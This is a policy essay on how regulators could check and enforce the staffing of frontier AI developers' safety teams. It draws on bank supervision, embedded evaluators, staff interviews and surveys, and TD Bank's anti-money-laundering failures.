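The most serious objection is capture, meaning that officials begin to serve the company's interests instead of the public's. They may hope for a job there, or come to see things the way the company's staff do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and a workplace where people were reluctant to disagree. Supervisors also choose what to pursue and keep most of it confidential, so outsiders can't see which questions they dropped. The same secrecy could protect a supervisor who makes unreasonable demands.

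Wills lists several remedies, including reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised. Both would be harder in AI safety, where few people have even five years' experience and a long ban would put off recruits. He also suggests examining the same issue at several companies at once, which would work well for safety staffing. In a single month, the regulator could ask every developer to list the last five times its safety staff requested a delay. If one company had no examples, its staff might have had nothing to object to or might have given up objecting, and the supervisor could then interview them.

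Companies can also evade supervision, since managers can talk to staff in private and choose which records to point out. Defenders reply that all regulation has this problem, and that supervisors are best placed to deal with it because they can keep asking questions and create difficulties for a company that hides things. That is a good reason to prefer supervision to an annual report, but supervisors may still miss what matters. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were on site. A supervisor who sat near an AI safety team every day might likewise get used to a growing backlog.

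### What an audit examines

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels. An audit of a model might check whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures what it should. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as monitoring and incident response. A governance audit examines who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board, so it is the most likely of the three to find that managers overrule the safety staff. Auditors could use evidence such as organisation charts, incident records and staff interviews.

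Gomez and colleagues expect the findings of governance audits to stay valid longest, because governance structures "change infrequently". That may be true of banks, but a developer that reorganises as often as OpenAI would need quarterly or continuous audits, both of which the paper lists as options.

An internal audit covers competence and resources only if the board-approved audit plan includes them. Because the company pays the auditors, whether they are its own staff or an outside firm, their independence depends on the board's willingness to protect them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in a company dominated by its founder. They also found little evidence that existing outside checks on frontier developers cover how the companies are run, rather than only narrow technical claims.

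A developer can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It hires a certification body, which audits its management system, returns for a shorter audit each year and reassesses the whole system after three years. The standard covers staff, requiring the company to provide the resources its system needs, decide what skills people must have and keep evidence that they have them.

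But the company sets the required level of skill. If it decides that an evaluator needs a two-day course, the auditor will mostly look for proof of attendance. The auditor is unlikely to find out whether the evaluator can recognise a deceptive model, or whether eight evaluators are enough. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had this certificate. The certificate still has some value, because the company has to write down the skills that the work requires, and a regulator could use that document to draw up a staffing baseline.

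In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed four assurance levels to show how thorough an audit was. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. At a higher level, an auditor checking a claim about staffing might examine payroll records and interview staff in private instead of accepting a manager's statement.

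A high assurance level doesn't guarantee that the auditor looked at staff. An audit could rigorously examine how model weights are protected and not cover the people who review alerts. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that AVERI wants auditors to examine a company's practices as well as its models, and that it supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. For now, developers choose and usually pay their own auditors. A regulator could reduce the temptation to choose a lenient one by assigning auditors itself and billing the developer.

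### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI mentioned "editorial independence".

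In the negotiations, however, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies had reason to fear leaks, because an evaluator may later work with a rival. In August, METR, a non-profit and the best known of these evaluators, disclosed two security incidents of its own, though it believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information.

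Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

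OpenAI took longer and gave less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. The table compares the arrangements with the clearest rules on staff.

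| Evaluator and host | Size or length | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Staff encouraged to share information | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI; others only after Apollo tells the company | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
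| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what a check on safety staff would need. Its employees can see much of what the risk assessment teams see, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about the company's practices. They could notice that an evaluator had moved to a product team and ask why. So far METR has used its access for other questions, and its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November, covered misaligned behaviour and the automation of research.

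OpenAI's four pilots of embedded evaluation are unlikely to reveal much about its safety staff. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might complain about being overruled. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet people not on the approved list.

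Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports. If an engineer told Apollo that half the alert reviewers spent October on a product launch, Apollo would have to find the rota or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. The rule prevents rumours from appearing as findings. A regulator would want to be just as cautious about rumours, but without needing the company's permission to publish.

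Transluce accepts that its access is not "employee-level", and has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Such a record could show a regulator where to start investigating, for example if a developer had refused to let an evaluator meet the people who review alerts.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports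 that three outside researchers had six days on site in total and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

A small group can still do well if its question is narrow. One employee each from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Checking one claim about safety staff would be a similarly narrow job.

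Some outside evaluators are paid by the developer they assess and others are not. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and equipment, and even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, though a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with a developer they assess. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee by offending Anthropic.

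### Interviews about one staffing claim

Interviews can reveal pressure on staff that doesn't appear on an organisation chart. Some Boeing employees check aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law then interviewed more than 250 people and studied seven surveys. It reported in February 2024 that the new structure was better, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs.

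Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments interview employees of frontier AI developers. They favoured semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks everyone the same main questions and can follow up on the answers. Officials can then compare answers across employees, and the follow-up questions make it harder for employees to rely on prepared answers.

Suppose a safety case states that eight evaluators spend 80% of their time testing models for dangerous capabilities, and that they can delay a launch. The first half of the claim amounts to 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 full-time equivalents. An interviewer could see each evaluator alone and ask what they had worked on in each of the last 13 weeks, with their calendar open. If five confirm the 80% but three spent six of those weeks entirely on a product launch, the total is

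(5 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.8 × 7/13) ≈ 5.3 full-time equivalents.

If the three remembered correctly, the developer lost about a sixth of its testing without losing an evaluator. Test logs from the same weeks should show whether they did.

To check whether evaluators have the power to delay a launch, it is better to ask when one of them last wanted more time, whom they told and what happened next than to ask directly, because everyone knows they are supposed to say yes. The interviewer could then put the same questions to the product manager. If the evaluators describe two refusals and the manager remembers none, the emails from those days may settle it. If nobody has ever wanted more time, the interviews can't establish whether the power is real.

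The choice of interviewees matters a great deal. Suppose a safety team has 24 people, six of whom saw a manager suppress a warning. The table shows the chance that at least one of the six tells the interviewer, depending on how willing each is to talk.

| Chance that each witness would talk | Interview six people at random | Interview all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 57% | 98% |
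| 10% | 14% | 47% |

A regulator should therefore interview the whole team if it can, which would take 24 hours at an hour each. Interviewing everyone also protects witnesses, since managers can't work out who talked from the list of interviewees. If the developer chose the six interviewees, it could leave out every witness.

### Coaching, fear and shares

A developer may tell its staff what to say, or send a lawyer to sit in on their interviews. Some preparation is legitimate, because an engineer may need to check dates or find out what is legally privileged. To detect coaching, interviewers can look for the same unusual phrase in several answers, and ask about details that staff are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who else attended a meeting. They should also interview staff without a manager or company lawyer present, although an employee may want a lawyer of their own.

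Employees' fear of speaking candidly is harder to overcome. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but if colleagues believe Balesni, they will be less candid in interviews even if he is wrong.

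Shares also give people a reason to stay silent. An evaluator with $3 million of shares in a company about to go public could lose a lot by telling an official that the safety team no longer functions. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. A regulator could record each witness's holdings and give extra weight to testimony that goes against the witness's financial interest.

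Former employees are freer to speak than current staff, but some are biased because they are angry or work for a rival. Their knowledge also goes out of date within months if the company keeps reorganising. A regulator could offer a confidential exit interview to everyone who leaves a safety role and ask each person the same questions. One person's complaint about a manager may reflect a personal quarrel, but if four of the last five people to leave the biology team independently say that the manager kept giving them product work, the regulator should look at the team's records.

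### Surveys and reporting channels

An anonymous survey reaches more people than interviews do and is easy to repeat. The EU's Code of Practice mentions one that asks whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. If 28 members of a 40-person safety team answer and 21 say yes, the developer could report that 75% are comfortable. But if all 12 who didn't answer are uncomfortable, the true figure is 21 out of 40, or 53%. A regulator would want the response rate as well as the result, and a falling response rate may also be a warning sign.

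Surveys work less well for the smallest teams, because if only three people work on biological risk, a manager can guess who wrote the one unhappy answer. The regulator or an outside firm should collect the answers and give the company results only for larger groups. Companies already treat staff surveys as evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal survey of how staff use AI models among the unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A survey about safety work could ask what share of the last month respondents spent on other tasks, and whether anyone had overruled them without giving a reason.

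A reporting channel lets employees come forward at any time, without waiting for a regulator to survey or interview them. The EU AI Office opened one in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox, so an official can ask for evidence such as a staff rota. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That may be little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her, though California's whistleblower law might protect her.

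A reporting channel that receives no reports proves very little, because staff may be content, frightened or unaware that it exists. A report also has to describe something the regulator can act on. Losing half the reviewers, for example, is a breach only if a law or an approval required the developer to keep them. A staffing baseline would make such reports much more useful, because an employee could point to the entry that was no longer true.

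Courts can go further and make people testify under oath. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the Attorney General's allegation that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the case goes ahead, lawyers may question safety staff about that culture, but only after dozens of alleged incidents. A routine interview might have revealed the same problem earlier.

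### Could a regulator judge the answers?

An official who doesn't understand the work will struggle to tell whether a fluent explanation is also a good one. Governments have hired some people who can. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on matters other than frontier safety. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It probably has the most relevant expertise of any government body, but it has no legal power to make a developer answer its questions.

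The US body, CAISI, is smaller. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, enough to pay about 33 people $300,000 each. Staffing dedicated teams like the Federal Reserve's for five developers would take at least 75 people. METR, a non-profit, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so a specialist who wants to scrutinise AI developers may find a better-paid job at a non-profit than in government.

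Not every official has to be able to do alignment research. An experienced bank examiner or nuclear inspector could establish that three evaluators had spent six weeks on a product launch, or that a head of safety had asked for more staff and been refused. Judging whether the remaining evaluators are competent requires specialists, but a regulator might manage with a few who moved between companies. Ten specialists would allow two for each of five developers, in addition to the generalists.

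Former safety staff are the obvious people to recruit as inspectors because they know which tests people skip when a launch is close. But they may also have friends at the company and own shares in it, so they should sell the shares and not inspect their old employer for a few years. Developers could also lend staff to the regulator to inspect only other companies, but those companies would have good reason to worry about their trade secrets.

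The regulator could test its officials on a fictional developer before sending them to real ones. The test could include a staffing baseline, a payroll and actors to interview, with some hidden weaknesses, such as five safety cases that all rely on one reviewer. If most officials missed that reliance, the regulator would need better training or different recruits before it could trust their reports on a real company.

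## How often to check and how to act on a shortfall

The harm from a loss of safety staff depends on how soon the regulator finds out and what it does next. Suppose an inspector discovers that a third of a developer's alert reviewers have gone. If they left last week, the developer may be able to replace them before anyone takes advantage of the gap, but if they left a year ago, thousands of dangerous conversations may have gone unread.

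### How long a shortfall can go unnoticed

Suppose a regulator checks a developer every *T* months, and a shortfall begins at a random moment between two checks. The next check comes *T*/2 months later on average. If each check detects the shortfall with probability *p*, the regulator needs 1/*p* checks on average, so it misses the shortfall 1/*p* − 1 times before finding it. Each miss adds *T* months. The expected delay is therefore

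*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

If annual checks always detect a shortfall, they do so an average of 12 × (1 − 1/2) = 6 months after it begins. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting it, the average delay is 12 × (2 − 1/2) = 18 months, and a quarter of shortfalls remain undetected after two checks.

The regulator could also require developers to report shortfalls themselves. If developers report 80% of shortfalls after one month, and the rest take an average of 18 months to find through an annual check that has a 50% chance of detecting each one, the average time to detection falls to (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 18) = 4.4 months.

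| Arrangement | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|
| Annual checks that detect half of shortfalls | 18 |
| Annual checks that detect every shortfall | 6 |
| Quarterly checks that detect half | 4.5 |
| Annual checks that detect half, plus the duty to report | 4.4 |
| Quarterly checks that detect half, plus the duty to report | 1.7 |

A duty to report shortens the average delay about as much as three extra checks a year, and it costs the regulator much less. But the 20% of shortfalls that nobody reports still last 18 months on average under annual checks, and these probably include the ones a developer most wants to hide. Quarterly checks find shortfalls sooner on average than perfect annual ones only if each check detects more than 40% of them, so four quick headcounts a year may be worth less than one long visit with interviews.

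The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the shortfall. If the staffing baseline omits an important role, an inspector who relies on it will miss a vacancy in that role every year, so there is no limit on how long detection could take. Changing the inspector or the method from time to time would help.

Even six months is a long time in AI development. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in July that GPT-4 had led the group's capabilities index for about a year, longer than any model since. The median lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the leading model would change about eleven times in 18 months.

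Those changes involve several companies, but a single company can also release several models within months. Suppose Anthropic had lost half its evaluators on 24 November 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.5, and a regulator had found out six months later. The depleted team would have had to test Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the meantime, going by Epoch AI's list of release dates.

### Calendar, event and new-hazard checks

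Checks on a fixed timetable don't depend on anyone noticing a change, so they can catch a slow decline that nobody has reported. But they miss shortfalls that begin and end between visits, and a developer can prepare for them, as nursing homes did by adding nurses when inspectors were due. The regulator could instead visit on a random day in each calendar year, so that developers wouldn't know when to prepare. If every visit detects any existing shortfall, the average delay before detection would rise from six months under fixed annual visits to seven, which seems a small drawback.

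An event can also trigger a check. The regulator could require notice when a named person leaves, when the developer reorganises its safety work, or when any team falls more than 10% below its baseline. Not every departure needs a review. If the regulator adopted ONR's exemption for like-for-like replacements, a developer could replace one biologist without assessing the risk. The exemption doesn't cover several changes in the same area, so the developer would have to assess the risk of replacing four of its five biologists in one quarter.

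Event triggers miss declines that happen without a specific event, such as when the workload outgrows the team. They also rely on the developer to report honestly and on its staff to recognise when a change matters.

The third kind of trigger is a new hazard, such as a more capable model, or an existing model that gains access to a web browser and a bank account. It makes sense to check before the release because the safety staff's workload is about to grow. But a developer may lose half its reviewers without releasing anything, and this trigger would not prompt a check. The trigger also depends partly on the staff being checked, because a developer needs good evaluators to notice that a model has become more dangerous. If they have left, the model may seem harmless and the check may never happen.

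A sensible system would require staffing records every quarter and one thorough, unannounced visit a year. The developer would report the loss of a named person within ten days, as US airlines do, and give advance notice of planned cuts and reorganisations. Before training or releasing a more capable model, it would show that its staff could handle the extra work. If the only expert on pathogens resigned in March and the developer said nothing, the regulator could see the gap in the first-quarter records. If she stayed but had twice as many models to test, the review before the next release should reveal her heavier workload.

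This would be a lot of work for a small regulator, and continuous supervision might make some of the separate checks unnecessary. The release review has the strongest case for keeping, because a new model may have millions of users by the next quarterly check.

### TD Bank's flat budget

A regulator can detect a shortfall and still fail to end it. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, let its defences against money laundering fall behind its growth for years, although managers and directors knew it was short of staff. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break anti-money-laundering law. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* blames senior executives who prioritised a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets should not rise from year to year.

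The fullest account is FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued by the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. TD Bank admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of this account. From 2017 to 2019, the bank's spending on anti-money-laundering work stayed roughly flat while its assets grew much faster. The global head of that work and the US compliance officer both listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment in some of their annual self-assessments.

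In 2016 the head of the investigations unit told senior colleagues that the unit was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting before hiring. The next year this manager predicted that related backlogs would be gone by December. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were overdue. Reports to the boards marked the investigation teams "red" from 2016 to 2019, and each time the compliance officer gave a forecast that proved too optimistic. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head's response included looking for ways to investigate less rigorously.

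The backlog cleared in 2020 after the bank hired more staff. By 2022 it had fewer staff than in 2020, while alerts kept rising. An event trigger would have detected that fall in headcount, but to detect the shortfall from 2017 to 2019, a regulator would have needed to compare staff with workload.

Other weaknesses were harder to see because the paperwork was wrong. For years, internal reviews stated that the bank's software monitored a common type of electronic transfer, but it covered only the small international part, and nobody had tested it. The bank also told a regulator that it monitored the payment app Zelle. One of the rules it cited raised an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 within five business days, although Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. Reg Report's *Bank regulators worked together with law enforcement to secure $1.8 billion*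 (2024) quotes an official describing a programme that "appeared adequate on paper". An inspector could have found the flaw in the Zelle rule by sending a few suspicious test payments.

ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about the monitoring, and that $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92% of the total, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Most of those payments were surely innocent, so it is more telling that customers received over $5 billion from 2018 to 2021 while the bank was considering closing their accounts or had already decided to. For part of that time, one person reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts.

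The penalties came to $3.09 billion, Banking Dive reports, or about 16 months of profit at the US bank's 2023 rate. The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, so it could have hired much sooner. The hiring came before the penalties, which is evidence that an investigation can change a company's priorities, though the prospect of penalties presumably helped.

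### What the asset cap was for

A fine punishes past understaffing but doesn't stop the risk from growing while a company rebuilds its team. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, therefore also limited the size of TD's two US banks. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) caps their combined assets at $434 billion, the level on 30 September 2024, until they have made the required repairs and the OCC ends the order. If they miss the approved deadline, the OCC can make them reduce their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. Three full reductions from the cap would leave about $349 billion.

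The cap gives managers a reason to finish the repairs, because every month they take delays growth. It also keeps the gap between risk and staff from widening. The OCC (2024) announced the cap together with a measure to make the bank invest enough in the repairs. Before paying a dividend, the board must certify that it has given the repairs appropriate staff and resources, and explain why the current allocation is enough. This gives shareholders a reason to want the posts filled too.

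Several of the order's other terms would suit an AI developer. Until its procedures improve, the bank must get the OCC's clearance before launching any new product, and after that it needs clearance only for the riskier ones. If the compliance officer leaves, the OCC has to clear the replacement. The bank must also report any backlog in reviewing suspicious activity to its board in writing, with a copy to the OCC's examiner within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise ask a developer to report whenever serious alerts have waited longer than the safety case allows.

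Other banks quickly checked whether their own compliance teams were large enough, according to American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*. This suggests the TD case worked as a warning, but it came more than a decade after FinCEN first penalised the bank, in 2013, partly for poor staff training.

### A ladder of responses

A regulator whose only sanction is a huge fine or a ban will probably ignore small shortfalls. It needs smaller measures that it can take early, and current AI laws don't provide some of these. One possible sequence has five steps.

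| Step | When the regulator would use it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A post is empty or a team is below its baseline | Reply within a week, with records |
| Repair plan | The explanation confirms a shortfall | Fill the gap by an agreed date and report progress |
| Temporary substitutes | The safety case needs the missing work now | Bring in qualified people or reduce the workload |
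| Stop to new work | The developer misses the deadline, or can't safely assess its next model | Pause the affected training or release |
| Suspension | A model in use is unsafe without the missing staff | Withdraw the model or its dangerous functions |

The regulator should be able to skip steps in an emergency. For example, it should not wait a week for an explanation if nobody is left who can shut down a misbehaving model.

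Many cases should end at the first step. The missing person may be on leave, or a tool may have taken over the work and passed a test. If a reorganisation caused the problem, reversing the reorganisation may be the quickest fix. ONR suggests that operators remain able to reverse a change for a suitable period if the change could have serious consequences.

A repair plan needs deadlines and a named person responsible for each action. TD had to name those people in its plan, submit it within 120 days, and then report progress every quarter. An AI developer could work faster because its safety organisation is much smaller. The plan should also address the cause of the shortfall. If managers earn bonuses for launching on time but not for keeping safety teams staffed, new recruits may soon end up working on launches.

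Temporary substitutes can do harm if their work is poor. TD hired contractors to reduce its backlog, and its employees complained of "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work" that created more confusion. An AI regulator could test substitutes with the same planted alerts as permanent staff before counting them toward the required staff.

Reducing the workload may be quicker than finding people. In the earlier example, the developer had 24 alert reviewers, enough to keep five on shift, and received twelve alerts an hour. If nine leave, the remaining 15 can keep only three on shift. Those three could handle at most nine alerts an hour, so the backlog would grow without limit. But if the developer restricted the uses that cause half the alerts, only six would arrive each hour, and three reviewers would start on about 98% of them within an hour. Most customers might not notice, and the developer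 could lift the restriction as it hired.

### What a stop would leave running

TD said its customers would have uninterrupted service under the cap, and a pause in training or releases would likewise leave an AI developer's existing customers unaffected. That makes a pause easier to impose, but the models already in use would keep running and producing alerts. If the developer is short of alert reviewers, a pause won't help clear those alerts, except perhaps by freeing engineers to work on them.

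What the developer has to stop should depend on which staff are missing. A shortage of evaluators is a good reason to delay the next model, which they would have tested, while a shortage of reviewers calls for limits on the current model. If security staff are missing, even switching off the service isn't enough, because someone could still steal the weights from the developer's computers. A pause on public releases also doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research, so whoever orders the pause would have to specify whether that use may continue.

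During a stop on releases, the regulator should still be able to allow those that make a model safer, such as a fix for a weakness in its filters. Similarly, the OCC can temporarily lift TD's asset limit in unusual circumstances.

Suspending a model hurts people who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' records. A regulator will hesitate to do that, and a developer that expects this may not take the threat seriously. A threat to suspend only one function, such as autonomous web browsing, is more believable because the hospital could keep its summaries. The regulator could also block new customers first and give existing ones time to move.

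When a regulator suspends a developer, customers who move to other companies add to the work of those companies' safety staff. Suppose three developers have 30%, 35% and 35% of all use. If the first closes and its customers divide equally between the other two, each will have 50%, and its use will have grown by 43%. Both might then have too few reviewers, even though neither had cut any staff. Before a full suspension, the regulator should find out whether the remaining developers could handle the extra work.

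Rebuilding a team may take longer than a regulator would like to allow. TD could nearly double its staff in six months because investigating money laundering is an established occupation. Suppose an AI developer has lost 20 of its 40 alignment researchers. If it hires two a month and loses one to rivals, it needs 20 months to get back to 40, plus time for the newest recruits to become useful. A strict four-month deadline would tempt it to hire anyone with a plausible CV. TD put managers with no anti-money-laundering experience in charge of important parts of that work.

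Two developers ordered to rebuild their safety staff at the same time might hire from each other. The regulator could instead let them reduce the number of staff they need by supporting fewer models or delaying the next one. It could also set a separate deadline for each function, such as two months for alert reviewers, whom a developer can train, and a year for people who can find new kinds of deception.

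### Whether harsh sanctions encourage concealment

A developer may stay silent about a shortfall if reporting it leads to a costly stop. Suppose a report would cost the developer $200 million in delayed releases, while silence carries a 50% chance of discovery, which would cost $300 million. The expected cost of silence is then $150 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. If a prompt report led only to a $20 million repair plan, reporting would be much cheaper than silence.

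Raising the cost of being caught to $500 million would also make reporting a shortfall cheaper than hiding it, since hiding it would then cost a developer $250 million on average. But this works only if the regulator doesn't raise the cost of reporting as well. If it responds to every shortfall with the same severity, developers have little reason to report them. With annual checks that detect half of shortfalls, the average delay would rise from 4.4 months to 11.2 if fear of the regulator's response cut the share that developers report from 80% to 40%.

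Financial regulators already make some allowance for this. One of the ten factors FinCEN considers when it sets a penalty is whether the company disclosed the violation promptly and voluntarily. The investigation of TD did not begin with a disclosure by the bank, and TD had not disclosed everything. FinCEN praised the quality of the bank's cooperation but found that the bank had seriously undermined that cooperation by being slow to reveal continuing problems.

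An AI regulator could go further and promise not to fine a developer that reports an unplanned shortfall within, say, ten days and keeps to its repair plan. The developer would still have to fill the posts or reduce the work. The promise shouldn't cover planned cuts made without notice, or shortfalls reported only after the regulator has asked for the payroll. It should also end for a developer that keeps reporting the same shortfall, since otherwise the developer could avoid fines by reporting instead of hiring.

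If the missing staff leave a model dangerous today, the regulator cannot be lenient and has to restrict the model, even if the developer reported the shortfall honestly. Developers will understand this, so they will always have some reason to hide their worst shortfalls. To find those, the regulator will have to rely on its own checks and on employees who are willing to talk.
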